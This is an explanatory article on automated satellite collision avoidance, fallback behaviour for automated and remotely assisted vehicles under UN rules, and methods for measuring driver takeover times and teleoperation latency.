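Only the collision-avoidance software, not routine planning, could change a satellite's plan for the next 12 hours, or the next 3 hours if the satellite was climbing to or descending from its working orbit. A satellite in its working orbit typically fired its thrusters within about five hours of finalising a plan.

The satellite now moves if the calculated probability of collision is above 3 in 10 million, according to SpaceX (2026), the company's latest six-monthly report to the US Federal Communications Commission. It also applies limits on miss distance. The usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 is more than 300 times higher. Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns* reports that SpaceX used a threshold of 1 in 100,000 when it answered earlier criticism.

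People set these thresholds and the path each satellite should follow. SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations* (2022) describes how planners keep satellites away from the International Space Station and China's Tiangong station by predicting the satellites' paths several weeks ahead. They adjust those paths to stay outside a region that extends 5 km above and below each station, 40 km to either side, and 1,000 km ahead and behind. The automatic system handles any close approaches that remain. Other operators can also contact SpaceX staff at any hour, according to Starlink's *Satellite Operators* page.

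### Over 200,000 manoeuvres in six months

From 1 December 2025 to 31 May 2026, Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres, or one every 76 seconds. SpaceX's report gives averages of 36 manoeuvres a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one, which imply a fleet of about 9,800 satellites, though the report doesn't state the fleet's size.

| Period | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
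|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

De Selding, in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, notes that SpaceX lowered its threshold around the time of the first big jump, which makes the trend hard to interpret. The fleet has also grown. For both reasons, the fourfold rise doesn't mean that orbits became four times as dangerous.

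People could not review each manoeuvre at this rate. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take analysts about 285 hours a day. A company that relied on human approval would have to raise its threshold for manoeuvring, so automation affects how much risk an operator can remove as well as how fast it can respond.

Critics can reasonably object that almost all of these manoeuvres respond to false alarms. If each had responded to a collision probability of exactly 3 in 10 million, together they would have prevented about 0.06 collisions in six months. Each burn also uses propellant and makes the satellite's path harder for others to predict. SpaceX replies that it accepts the drawbacks of a cautious policy to protect low orbit.

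The size of the fleet supports SpaceX's case, because a threshold that suits an operator with one satellite may be too lax for an operator with thousands. If SpaceX had ignored 207,152 encounters, each with a collision probability just below the usual threshold of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of collisions would have been about 20. Most of the encounters were probably far less risky than that, but SpaceX doesn't publish the distribution.

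### Does human approval take too long?

SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and another company's satellite, whose operator was not sharing its plans. The two were due to pass about 9 km apart. Five hours before the encounter, the other satellite manoeuvred and the predicted miss distance fell to about 60 m. SpaceX's tracking system detected the change, and within an hour of the detection the Starlink satellite had planned an avoidance manoeuvre. SpaceX says the response might have failed if it had required human approval.

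That tracking system, also called Stargaze, uses the cameras that satellites already carry for working out which way they are pointing. Nearly 30,000 of these cameras record other objects as they pass, and the system turns the observations into new predictions and warnings within minutes.

The example supports fast tracking and screening more than it supports removing people. With four hours left, a 1 cm/s burn would shift a satellite about 430 m along its orbit. If an on-call operator had taken half an hour to approve it, the shift would have been about 380 m, and a slightly larger burn could have made up the difference. A 16-hour wait for screening results would have ended long after the encounter. Human approval is a much bigger obstacle when the operator must make more than a thousand such decisions a day.

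### How two careful satellites can collide

An automated satellite can avoid debris fairly easily because debris doesn't manoeuvre, but another automated satellite may change course at any time. Hejduk and colleagues warned that two fleets with short planning times could manoeuvre into each other because neither could share its plans fast enough.

Suppose satellites A and B belong to different fleets, and the last shared predictions put them at the same height where their paths cross. Each satellite has since updated the estimate of its own position but has no newer information about the other.

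- A now expects to be 40 m higher than its old prediction. It assumes that it will pass above B, so it climbs another 300 m to widen the gap.
- B now expects to be 20 m higher than its old prediction. It assumes that it will pass above A, so it also climbs another 300 m.

Each manoeuvre makes sense given the information available, but the satellites are still only 20 m apart in height. They would have been 320 m apart if A had moved alone.

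In the 2023 system, screening ran every eight hours, while a satellite could fire its thrusters within five hours of finalising its plan. The satellite could therefore finish a manoeuvre before anyone learned of it from the next screening.

Something like this may already have happened with a crewed spacecraft. China moved its space station twice to avoid Starlink satellites. According to the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, cited in Astronomy, the Starlink satellite also appeared to take avoiding action on one of those occasions. It was unclear whether SpaceX would have told China about the manoeuvre.

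### Deciding which satellite moves

The simplest remedy is a right-of-way rule. Under an agreement between SpaceX and NASA, Starlink satellites move out of the way and NASA's stay on course unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. Hejduk and colleagues add that NASA must share its planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keep to them, which gives the normal screening process time to finish. The arrangement has worked, but it limits what NASA's satellites can do at short notice.

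SpaceX has a similar default with other operators and says its satellites usually move. Outside special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest six months. A rule of "we always move" works well as long as only one of the two fleets uses it. If both do, they have the same problem as satellites A and B.

For satellites passing through Starlink's orbits on the way to their own, SpaceX often divides responsibility by time. The other operator is responsible for avoiding a collision well ahead of the encounter, and SpaceX takes over closer to it. If the other operator fails to act, or acts but leaves too much risk, the Starlink satellite can still move.

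Automated fleets also need to share their plans much more often than every eight hours. Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* describes a free service that lets operators' computers submit planned paths and typically returns screening results in less than a minute. Starlink updates its own satellites' positions on the service hourly, so a very recent change of plan could still be missing.

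Hejduk and colleagues considered a stricter version in which the service would accept a new path only if it caused no dangerous conjunctions. They rejected it for several reasons. A path that was safe when submitted can become unsafe after a routine update, especially when solar activity makes air resistance hard to predict. Whoever submitted the next update would then have to move, even if the other satellite could do so more easily. This would give operators a reason to update their data less often, which would make everyone less safe.

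They chose a shared board instead. Each dangerous conjunction appears on it with one of three labels:

- **None:** neither operator has said what it will do.
- **Claimed:** one operator has promised to move and will soon submit a new path. The other should stay on course.
- **Refused:** an operator will not or cannot move, perhaps because its satellite has no working thrusters.

A "none" label is useful because each operator then knows that the other has not committed to a manoeuvre. In the Aeolus case, by contrast, ESA could not tell whether SpaceX had seen its messages.

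The board relies on operators to volunteer, and some may try to avoid the work. Suppose one operator needs 24 hours to prepare a manoeuvre and another needs only 12. If the faster one waits, the slower one has to choose between moving and trusting the other to act later. Hejduk and colleagues expect national regulators to review the records afterwards and deal with operators who don't do their share. Such reviews could discourage abuse over time, but they cannot settle a disagreement in the final hours before an encounter.

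### What the Starling test showed

NASA and SpaceX tested this kind of coordination with Starling, a group of four small NASA satellites that also plan their own manoeuvres. Starling was originally due to launch into the middle of the Starlink constellation at 550 km. NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit, but the satellites still passed close enough to Starlink for a useful test.

In 2023, Hejduk and colleagues described a planned nine-month experiment that would start in January 2024. The researchers would set the threshold far below the usual level, so that harmless encounters would trigger the system. People would watch the process, stop it if necessary, and handle any serious conjunctions manually.

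By March 2025, NASA had reported that Starling used the screening service to accept responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. Nathan Benz, the project's manager, said that SpaceX usually takes responsibility for moving, so the test reversed the normal roles.

The result shows that an automated satellite can claim a conjunction and act on the claim. In its account, NASA doesn't say how many encounters the experiment included, how long each step took or whether any attempts failed. It also describes a case where one side clearly accepted responsibility. The test would be harder if both satellites planned to move at the same time, or if a message between them was lost.

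NASA considers the time saved useful for more than safety. Coordination by phone and email can take several days, and Benz said that the team sometimes makes a manoeuvre that turns out to be unnecessary. The US Department of Commerce is now testing on-demand screening in its traffic coordination system. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*, adding Starlink allows large-scale testing of the service.

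### When the shared data are wrong

Fast software can still make a bad decision if another satellite's predicted path is wrong. SpaceX complains in its report that some operators submit physically implausible paths, understate their uncertainty or share nothing. It says that many Chinese and Russian operators provide neither their planned paths nor contact details. Bela reports in the *South China Morning Post* that SpaceX faces complaints too.

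SpaceX must also report every case in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk of a collision as intended. There were 22 in the latest six months.

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar predictions | 12 |
| Newly launched satellites without adequate screening or predictions | 5 |
| Temporary outage of Space-Track, the website that distributes US conjunction messages | 3 |
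| Missing or inaccurate path from another operator | 2 |

That is about one failure for every 9,400 manoeuvres, although SpaceX's figures have not been independently checked. SpaceX attributes all 22 failures to late or unreliable information, which neither a faster computer nor a faster operator would have fixed.

SpaceX is responding by tracking objects more often and pressing other operators to share better data. Stargaze should help most with satellites that move without warning. It is less clear how much it will help with the objects involved in the radar errors. Five of those 12 cases involved the same object, which has long booms and an elongated orbit.

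Solar storms are a more general problem because they heat the upper atmosphere and make drag even harder to predict. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) report in *An Orbital House of Cards* that nearly half of all working satellites in low orbit manoeuvred during a three-day storm in May 2024. Position errors can reach several kilometres during such storms, so a manoeuvre of a few hundred metres offers little assurance of avoiding a collision. Each manoeuvre also makes the satellite's path harder for everyone else to predict.

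Starlink satellites can recalculate their paths every ten minutes, and SpaceX publishes new predictions every hour. This limits how old the data become, but a prediction for tomorrow still depends on how the atmosphere behaves overnight.

### How long could satellites go without manoeuvring?

Satellites in low orbit now depend on collision-avoidance systems working almost all the time. Thiele and colleagues try to measure this dependence with the CRASH Clock, the expected time until a possible catastrophic collision if every satellite lost the ability to manoeuvre and control its orientation. A severe storm or a serious software failure might cause a similar loss of control.

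They divide low orbit into thin shells and treat the objects in each one like gas molecules moving at random. For satellites in one shell, the rate of dangerous encounters is

rate = ½ × n² × A × v × V

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A is the target area for an encounter, v is their typical relative speed and V is the volume of the shell. Doubling the number of satellites therefore makes encounters four times as frequent. In Starlink's main shell, around 550 km, the formula gives one dangerous encounter about every 11 days.

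Combining all shells and object types gave a clock of 5.5 days for June 2025, down from 164 days for January 2018. An update put it at 2.5 days on 4 May 2026. These are averages, so a collision could happen much sooner. A clock of 2.5 days implies a 33% chance of a dangerous encounter within 24 hours and about a 12% chance within eight.

The result depends heavily on which passes count as dangerous. The standard clock includes passes within 10 m between two satellites, 5 m between a satellite and a piece of debris, and 10 cm between two pieces of debris. Thiele and colleagues chose these distances because many satellites have long solar panels that could hit each other even when the satellites' centres are metres apart. But a pass at 10 m does not always end in a collision. Roughly halving the distances raises the clock for June 2025 from 5.5 days to 23. The same adjustment would raise the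 May 2026 figure to roughly 10 days.

Operators also arrange each constellation so that its satellites don't meet, whereas the formula treats positions within a shell as random. Satellites would take time to drift out of these arrangements, so the risk just after a failure may be lower than the clock implies. Thiele and colleagues reply that simulations using real orbits agreed with their formula to within a factor of two. That check covered passes within 1 km and 100 m, and did not include drag or count actual collisions.

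A complete loss of control across all fleets is also an extreme assumption. A fault in one company's software would leave other satellites able to move, and many could avoid the affected fleet if they knew where it was. The clock is more useful for comparing years than for predicting when a collision would happen, and both sets of distances show a steep fall since 2018.

Thiele and colleagues stress that the clock does not measure the start of a runaway chain of collisions, which could take decades or centuries to develop. They say satellites could keep operating after a major collision in the short term, but at greater risk, and they compare such a collision to an oil spill.

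If Starlink's automation failed, its staff would face more than 1,100 manoeuvres a day at the current threshold, too many to decide on themselves. They would have to raise the threshold and deal with only the most dangerous encounters until the software was working again.

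## What should a machine do while no answer comes?

If Starlink's staff could deal with only the most dangerous encounters, the other satellites would get no instruction and stay on their current paths. Any machine that waits for a person does something in the meantime, even if nobody planned it. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback action, decide when it starts and leave enough time to complete it. A good fallback can prevent a crash when nobody answers, but it can also block a lane or waste fuel.

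### Setting the deadline

A fallback has to finish before the harm would happen:

latest start = harm deadline − fallback duration − margin

The harm deadline is the moment when harm would occur if the machine carried on as before. The margin covers errors in the other two figures.

Suppose a satellite may collide with another object at noon. Its fallback is a five-minute burn followed by 45 minutes of drifting to a safe height, and the designers add a ten-minute margin, so the satellite has to start the burn by 11:00. The operator's deadline may be much earlier, because an instruction has to reach the satellite first. Tenacci, da Silva Pais Cabral and colleagues (2022) note in *Astroscale's Activities on Late Collision Avoidance and the CREAM 2 Programme* that satellites traditionally use a single ground station, so operators have to wait until the satellite is in view of it. If the last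 pass before 11:00 is at 08:00, an operator who decides at 08:30 is too late.

The formula must be applied more carefully to a braking car, because slowing down delays its arrival. At 30 m/s, a car would reach an obstacle 300 m ahead in 10 seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds but covers only 112.5 m, which the car would have covered in 3.75 seconds at full speed. With a one-second margin, the car can wait at most 10 − 3.75 − 1 = 5.25 seconds before braking. An engineer who subtracted the full 7.5 seconds would give the driver only 1.5 seconds to respond.

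The fallback also shouldn't depend on whatever has just failed. A car that has lost its connection can't use a fallback that needs a remote worker's approval, and a car whose rear sensors have failed may be unable to change lanes safely.

Designers also have to decide what the machine does with an answer that arrives after the fallback has begun. Cancelling a satellite's burn halfway through, for example, could leave the satellite on a path nobody has checked. As with outdated advice to a driverless car, the machine should accept a late answer only if it is still safe to follow.

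### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an international vehicle rule from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets exact times for what a car must do when its driver doesn't respond. It covers systems that drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a takeover request, or "transition demand", and the following steps begin.

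| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, stops any video or other entertainment on its built-in screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger, with vibration if the car is moving |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over: hazard lights on, braking normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
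| At standstill | Switches the automation off, keeps the hazard lights on and stays put until someone drives it away |

The ten seconds are a minimum wait, and the regulation sets no maximum. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 361 m in ten seconds and another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s², so it must issue the request at least about 525 m before the exit.

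For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. This may leave less than ten seconds for a response. At 130 km/h, a car that detects a blocked lane 250 m ahead would reach it in about seven seconds. The regulation requires the automation to keep driving during the wait and to be able to stop behind a blockage by itself. In this example, braking at a moderate 2.6 m/s² is enough if the car starts at once.

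Two exceptions allow the car to act sooner:

- **Severe failure:** the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately if, for example, it loses power, its brakes fail or a tyre suddenly deflates. Manufacturers must declare which failures have this effect.
- **Imminent collision:** if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid a collision, the car must brake as hard as necessary or swerve. It doesn't wait for the driver, and the automation keeps operating afterwards.

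A driver can still take over after the minimum risk manoeuvre has started. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or mirrors. The car may weaken or ignore driver input that would cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay the handover until the danger has passed.

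Ten seconds is longer than most drivers take in experiments, but the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed 25.7 seconds. A car travelling at 130 km/h and following the minimum times would have stopped after 19 seconds, before that driver responded.

To reduce such cases, the regulation requires the car to monitor the driver before any request. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues the takeover request. A car could therefore drive for 55 seconds after its driver falls asleep before it starts to stop, covering about 2 km at 130 km/h. This delay is acceptable only because the automation can still drive during that time.

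These rules date from the version that took effect in January 2023 and raised the speed limit for such systems from 60 to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a record of the amendments, summarises four later supplements, mostly about lane changes and technical wording. None of the summaries mentions a change to the ten-second wait. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a supplement, due for a vote in March 2027, on cars that can use the system in several territories.

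### The newer global rules

The same forum adopted a broader regulation on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses and trucks, including driverless ones, and binds countries that choose to apply it. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a parallel technical regulation serves as a template for other countries, including the United States and China, which must each decide whether to put it into national law.

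The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the new rules explains that they rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

The rules also replace the minimal risk condition with a "mitigated risk condition", arguably a more accurate name, since a stopped car can still be in a dangerous place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which the regulation determines when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how. The vehicle would normally end up fully stopped with its parking brake on.

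An early draft of the guidance suggested that some automated features could meet a lower standard than others, depending on whether they relied on a person to take over. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed a correction requiring all of these features to aim to stop in a safe place where traffic rules allow it.

A fixed ten-second wait is easy to test but doesn't vary with the driver or road. A safety case lets the manufacturer choose a deadline to suit the vehicle, but the authority then has to judge whether the choice is sound.

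### What the driverless car companies promise

A driverless car needs a fallback that works without anyone on board. Five of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey described one. According to Interiano, Aurora's trucks must stay safe when no answer comes, "for whatever reason."

Waymo says in its letter that a car that loses contact with its remote workers can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. Zoox's robotaxis can also pull over without a connection. Nuro's vehicles "come to a safe state", while Motional's stop in a safe position, moving to one if necessary. If Motional's workers can't solve the problem remotely, the company may send someone to the car.

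These design descriptions include no test results, and none of the companies says how long a vehicle waits for an answer before it starts a fallback. Most of the descriptions cover a lost connection, which is easier to detect than a slow reply. A car in a long queue for a worker may still have a good connection, so a fallback that starts only when the connection fails would leave it waiting. Aurora's requirement most clearly covers both lost connections and slow replies.

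### Stop, pull over or keep going?

Stopping in the lane is the simplest fallback because it needs little more than working brakes. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it needs a free place to stop and may need sensors covering the sides and rear. Continuing slowly can take the car past a bad stopping place, such as a tunnel or a railway crossing, but only if the automation can still drive reliably.

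On a fast road, stopping in the lane creates a new hazard for the traffic behind. Suppose a driver comes round a bend at 30 m/s, sees a stopped car 100 m ahead and takes 1.5 seconds to start braking. The driver then has 55 m left and must brake at about 8.2 m/s² to stop in time, which is harder than the emergency stop in the earlier examples. If the car ahead is still moving at 10 m/s, the driver needs to brake at only about 2.9 m/s² to match its speed in time. Continuing slowly is safer in this example, provided the road ahead is clear.

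Above 60 km/h, Regulation 157 permits only systems that can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane. It normally waits at least three seconds before changing lanes, and is meant to avoid making an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.7 m/s². If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop partly across the lane marking.

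On a quiet street at low speed, stopping in the lane may be the better choice, especially if the car has lost some of its sensors. But even there, a stopped car can block a fire engine, and one that stops on a level crossing must be moved quickly. Tesla says it allows remote driving so that badly placed vehicles can be moved.

### A satellite cannot stop

When an operator doesn't answer, a satellite that takes no action stays on its current path. If that path leads to a collision, the operator's silence has the same result as deciding to accept the risk. The operator can instead upload a manoeuvre in advance, which the satellite carries out unless the operator vetoes it.

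To compare the two defaults, suppose an operator receives 100 warnings. On the last day, the risk has faded for 80 of them, and the other 20 still have a collision probability of 1 in 1,000. The operator decides correctly every time, but 5% of the instructions never reach the satellite.

| Default | What happens when the instruction is lost |
|---|---|
| Hold course unless told to move | One satellite in real danger fails to move |
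| Move unless vetoed | Four satellites move unnecessarily |

Holding course leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision across the 100 warnings. Moving unless a human vetoes it removes most of that risk and takes four small burns, each using perhaps a few grams of propellant, so it looks like the better choice for dangerous encounters.

But the prepared manoeuvre can go out of date. Another satellite may have moved into the new path since analysts checked it the day before, or the other operator may have agreed to move on the understanding that this satellite would stay on course. The prepared manoeuvre therefore needs conditions for cancelling it. For instance, the satellite could cancel it if the last check is more than 12 hours old, or if the operator has uploaded a notice that the other satellite will move. If the risk is low or the other operator has taken responsibility, holding course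 is usually the better default.

A veto also works only if it reaches the spacecraft in time. With a single ground station, the operator may have to decide hours before the burn, without the latest tracking data. ESA's CREAM 2 programme, which Tenacci and colleagues describe, looked for other ways to send late commands. A faster route would help with either default, because the operator could decide closer to the encounter.

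### Why safe mode isn't enough

Most satellites enter a general fallback called safe mode after a serious fault. A satellite in safe mode typically stops its normal work, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions from the ground. This protects it from running out of power or losing contact while engineers investigate.

Safe mode does not help a satellite avoid a collision, because it leaves the satellite in almost the same orbit. It can even make a collision harder to avoid, because satellites often suspend their stored commands when they enter safe mode, and these may include a prepared avoidance burn. In low orbits, a change in orientation can also change the satellite's air resistance, so it gradually departs from its predicted path.

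If a satellite enters safe mode at 09:00 with a collision-avoidance burn due at 11:15, its operator may have only one or two ground station passes in which to restore it. Unless the other object is debris, the operator should immediately tell whoever controls it that the satellite may be unable to move. Designers could let the burn run even in safe mode, but firing the thrusters is risky if they or the orientation controls caused the fault.

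### Does a good fallback make delay harmless?

The companies are right that a car that can always stop safely by itself doesn't need a fast human answer to avoid a crash. But stopping has drawbacks each time, and slow answers make the car stop more often.

Disruption can grow suddenly when many machines wait for the same reason, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. In the earlier queueing example, 250 requests arrive each minute and workers can answer 140. If each car pulls over after two minutes without an answer, then within about five minutes of the start of the surge, roughly 110 cars a minute would be looking for somewhere to stop. Each might stop safely, but together they could fill every available space and block the street. If the workers kept opening expired requests, they would also waste time on answers the cars could no longer use.

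Cars with drivers can fail together too. If snow hides the lane markings on a motorway, 1,000 cars might issue takeover requests within a few minutes. If 0.3% of their drivers don't respond within ten seconds, as in the earlier illustrative distribution, three cars will begin to stop on the same snowy stretch of road.

Companies can reduce this risk by acting before the queue forms. Zoox told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote workers are and can make fewer robotaxis available or call in more staff. Companies can also give cars a fallback that keeps traffic moving, such as crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out without waiting for confirmation, when they can do so safely.

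Regulators may struggle to measure the harm that fallbacks cause. The draft of the new UN rules required manufacturers to report when a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from two months before the rules were adopted, points out that the draft did not require a report if the vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. On that reading, if a car stopped across the entrance to a fire station, the manufacturer would not have to report it as a failed fallback.

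## How is human response time measured?

An engineer who sets a ten-second deadline needs to know how many people will miss it. Experiments can help, but their results depend on what the researchers count as a response, whether participants expected the request, and how the analysis treats people who never responded. The machine's own delays need to be measured separately. In one remotely driven car, they totaled half a second, not including the driver's reaction time.

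### An experiment from start to finish

To measure how quickly drivers take over when motorway automation reaches roadworks, a carmaker should start the clock when the warning tone leaves the loudspeaker, which may be slightly later than when the software triggers it. Drivers also shouldn't get an earlier clue that they need to take over. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues left out of their analysis, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the takeover request, so it was unclear which they had responded to. The researchers excluded 16 publications for problems of this kind.

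The measured response time can vary several-fold depending on which event is chosen as the end of the response. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists the definitions used in earlier studies. In one of those studies, drivers looked back at the road after about 1.4 seconds but took 5.7 to 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel. The carmaker should record several events, from the first glance to steady driving, and decide before the experiment which one it will compare with the deadline.

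A simulator can log all these events on one computer. In a real car, the eye-tracking camera and the steering sensor may each have their own clock. If the clocks are 200 milliseconds apart, the measured interval between a glance and a steering movement will be wrong by 200 milliseconds. Researchers can synchronise the clocks over a network or by GPS, then check them with a signal that every device records. An error of a few milliseconds is negligible when the response takes seconds.

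Participants should resemble the people who will use the system, including older drivers and owners who have come to trust their cars. Researchers should give them a realistic distraction, such as a video, and assign them to test conditions at random. Researchers also need to include some drives without automation, because a driver who steers badly after a takeover may simply find the simulator hard to steer.

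The hardest part of measuring response time is making the request to take over unexpected. Favaro and colleagues tested 40 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself around a 7.6-mile loop. The automation handed back control at an S-shaped bend in one of four places. It signaled the request with a sound and an icon on the central screen, and drivers could see no hazard that would have led them to expect it. They knew that a request might come, but not when.

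Researchers also need to measure how well people respond. Favaro and colleagues had asked the drivers to stay in their lane. In 69% of cases the drivers left it unintentionally, yet all but one thought they had stayed in it. Half said they had not seen the icon. Of those who first responded by accelerating and steering, 32% later remembered braking instead. Sensor data are therefore much better evidence than interviews. The sensors also showed that the average maximum drift from the lane centre rose from 3 feet at 55 mph to 6.5 feet at 65 mph.

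### Counting people who never respond

Suppose 40 drivers receive a request with a ten-second deadline. Thirty-eight respond, after 2.8 seconds on average, and two are still watching videos when the deadline passes. If the researchers drop those two because they have no response time, they will report a 2.8-second average and no failures, even though 5% of the drivers failed to respond in time. With so few participants, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

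Recording ten seconds for drivers who had not responded by then understates their response times. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that the researchers know only that the value exceeds a limit. The safest way to report them is to give the share of all drivers who responded in time. The median is also usable, because it doesn't depend on exactly how slow the slowest drivers were.

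Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. An analysis that removes outliers may therefore remove the crashes.

Remote assistance has a less obvious version of this problem. A waiting car may resolve the situation itself and withdraw its request, as Waymo's cars usually do. If it withdraws the request after 20 seconds, the operations centre has gone 20 seconds without answering. Dropping withdrawn requests would make the centre look faster than it was, especially during a surge, so the analysis should treat them as censored too.

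### Where to run the test

| Setting | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | Researchers can safely repeat the same emergency | Participants face no danger and often expect something to happen |
| Test track | Drivers feel real braking and cornering | Drivers know that researchers control the hazards |
| Public-road data | The traffic and the consequences are real | Nobody controls the events, and companies may record them differently |
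| Unannounced drill in an operations centre | The staff, equipment and shifts are real | Repeats are few, and a drill can delay real work |

Researchers can also use a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person plays the part of the automation. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson used this approach to simulate a car with Level 2 and Level 3 automation. The design lets researchers study how people behave with a system that doesn't exist yet, but the hidden driver must be able to keep everyone safe.

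People could respond more slowly in a simulator because they are in no danger if they finish reading a sentence before responding. But someone who comes to a laboratory to try an automated car probably expects it to fail at some point, which could make them respond faster. These two errors may not cancel out.

Drivers get faster with repetition, so only their response to the first request shows how they react when surprised. Researchers should report it separately from responses to later requests, which reflect practice. Workers in an operations centre get regular practice with routine requests, but they may go months without seeing a power cut or a school bus with confusing signals.

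### Why road reports give faster times

Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers by drivers from four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72-second average from experiments. They used figures from *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019), which analyzed California's road-testing reports. They take the gap as a sign that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. They may be right, but the two averages differ in so many other ways that the gap doesn't measure the effect of using a real car.

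*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), which studied the first year of these reports, describes test drivers who had passed rigorous training, were constantly alert and took control whenever they felt it necessary, whereas many of the experiments gave ordinary people a distracting task. The paper reports average response times of 0.83 seconds for Google's drivers and 0.84 seconds for those of Mercedes-Benz. It also cites research on ordinary braking in which people were about 0.27 seconds slower in their own cars than in test vehicles. Dixit and colleagues expected owners of automated cars to be slower than test drivers too.

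The measurements also differed. California's rule counted the time from the alert until the driver "assumed manual control", without the steering and braking thresholds that many experiments use. Some companies reported only that the time was under one second, which Dixit and colleagues found too vague to analyse.

Studies also average response times differently. The four manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so their simple average would be at least 1.40 seconds. The 1.14-second figure must therefore give more weight to manufacturers that reported more takeovers. Zhang and colleagues weighted every experimental condition equally, regardless of how many people took part.

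A better comparison would give drivers the same task in both settings. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) did this with one group in a simulator and another in a Tesla. Favaro and colleagues list the average times as 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds in the car. Both are times to complete the takeover, so they are longer than times to a first input. The simulator average was about 1.5 times the car average, while the 2.72-second average is 2.4 times the average from road reports. The setting could therefore explain part of that gap, but this is only one study, and the two groups were made up of different drivers.

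*Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) states that only early versions of California's annual report required manufacturers to give disengagement reaction times, so later reports won't settle the question.

### Measuring the machine's delay

Remote driving adds delays in cameras, computers, networks and motors. Engineers measure two intervals:

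- **Camera to screen:** from an event in front of the car's camera until it appears on the remote driver's screen. Engineers call this glass-to-glass latency.
- **Motion to motion:** from the remote driver's first movement of the steering wheel until the wheel in the car moves.

Together they make up the end-to-end delay, which doesn't include the driver's reaction time.

Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2025), in *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the second interval with a magnet on each steering wheel. When a wheel turned, its magnet passed a sensor and a small computer recorded the time. The two clocks typically differed by 0.3 milliseconds. A sensor could be about one degree out of place, which causes an error of 10 milliseconds if the wheel turns at 100 degrees per second. The researchers put the overall accuracy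 at 10 to 15 milliseconds. In four tests, the median delay ranged from 768 to 931 milliseconds.

The same team then improved the method in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) by replacing the magnets with gyroscopes, which detect a wheel's rotation soon after it starts. When the car's wheel moved, the equipment lit a small lamp in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the remote screen detected the flash. GPS kept the two clocks within about 13 microseconds of each other.

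To measure the equipment's own error, the researchers put both gyroscopes on one wheel and the light sensor directly in front of the lamp. This made the true delay almost zero, but the equipment measured about 4 milliseconds on average and never more than 8. They then took more than 100 measurements on each of two commercial mobile networks in Luxembourg.

| Median delay | 4G | 5G |
|---|---|---|
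| Motion to motion | 318 ms | 311 ms |
| Camera to screen | 202 ms | 190 ms |
| End to end | 516 ms | 498 ms |

The motion-to-motion delay was less than half the 2025 figure, mainly because the researchers had changed how they detected the start of movement. The 2025 method registered movement only once the wheel had turned far enough for the magnet to reach the sensor. The car's steering controller sometimes moved the wheel unevenly, and the 2025 method counted that as extra delay, an error that accurate clocks couldn't correct.

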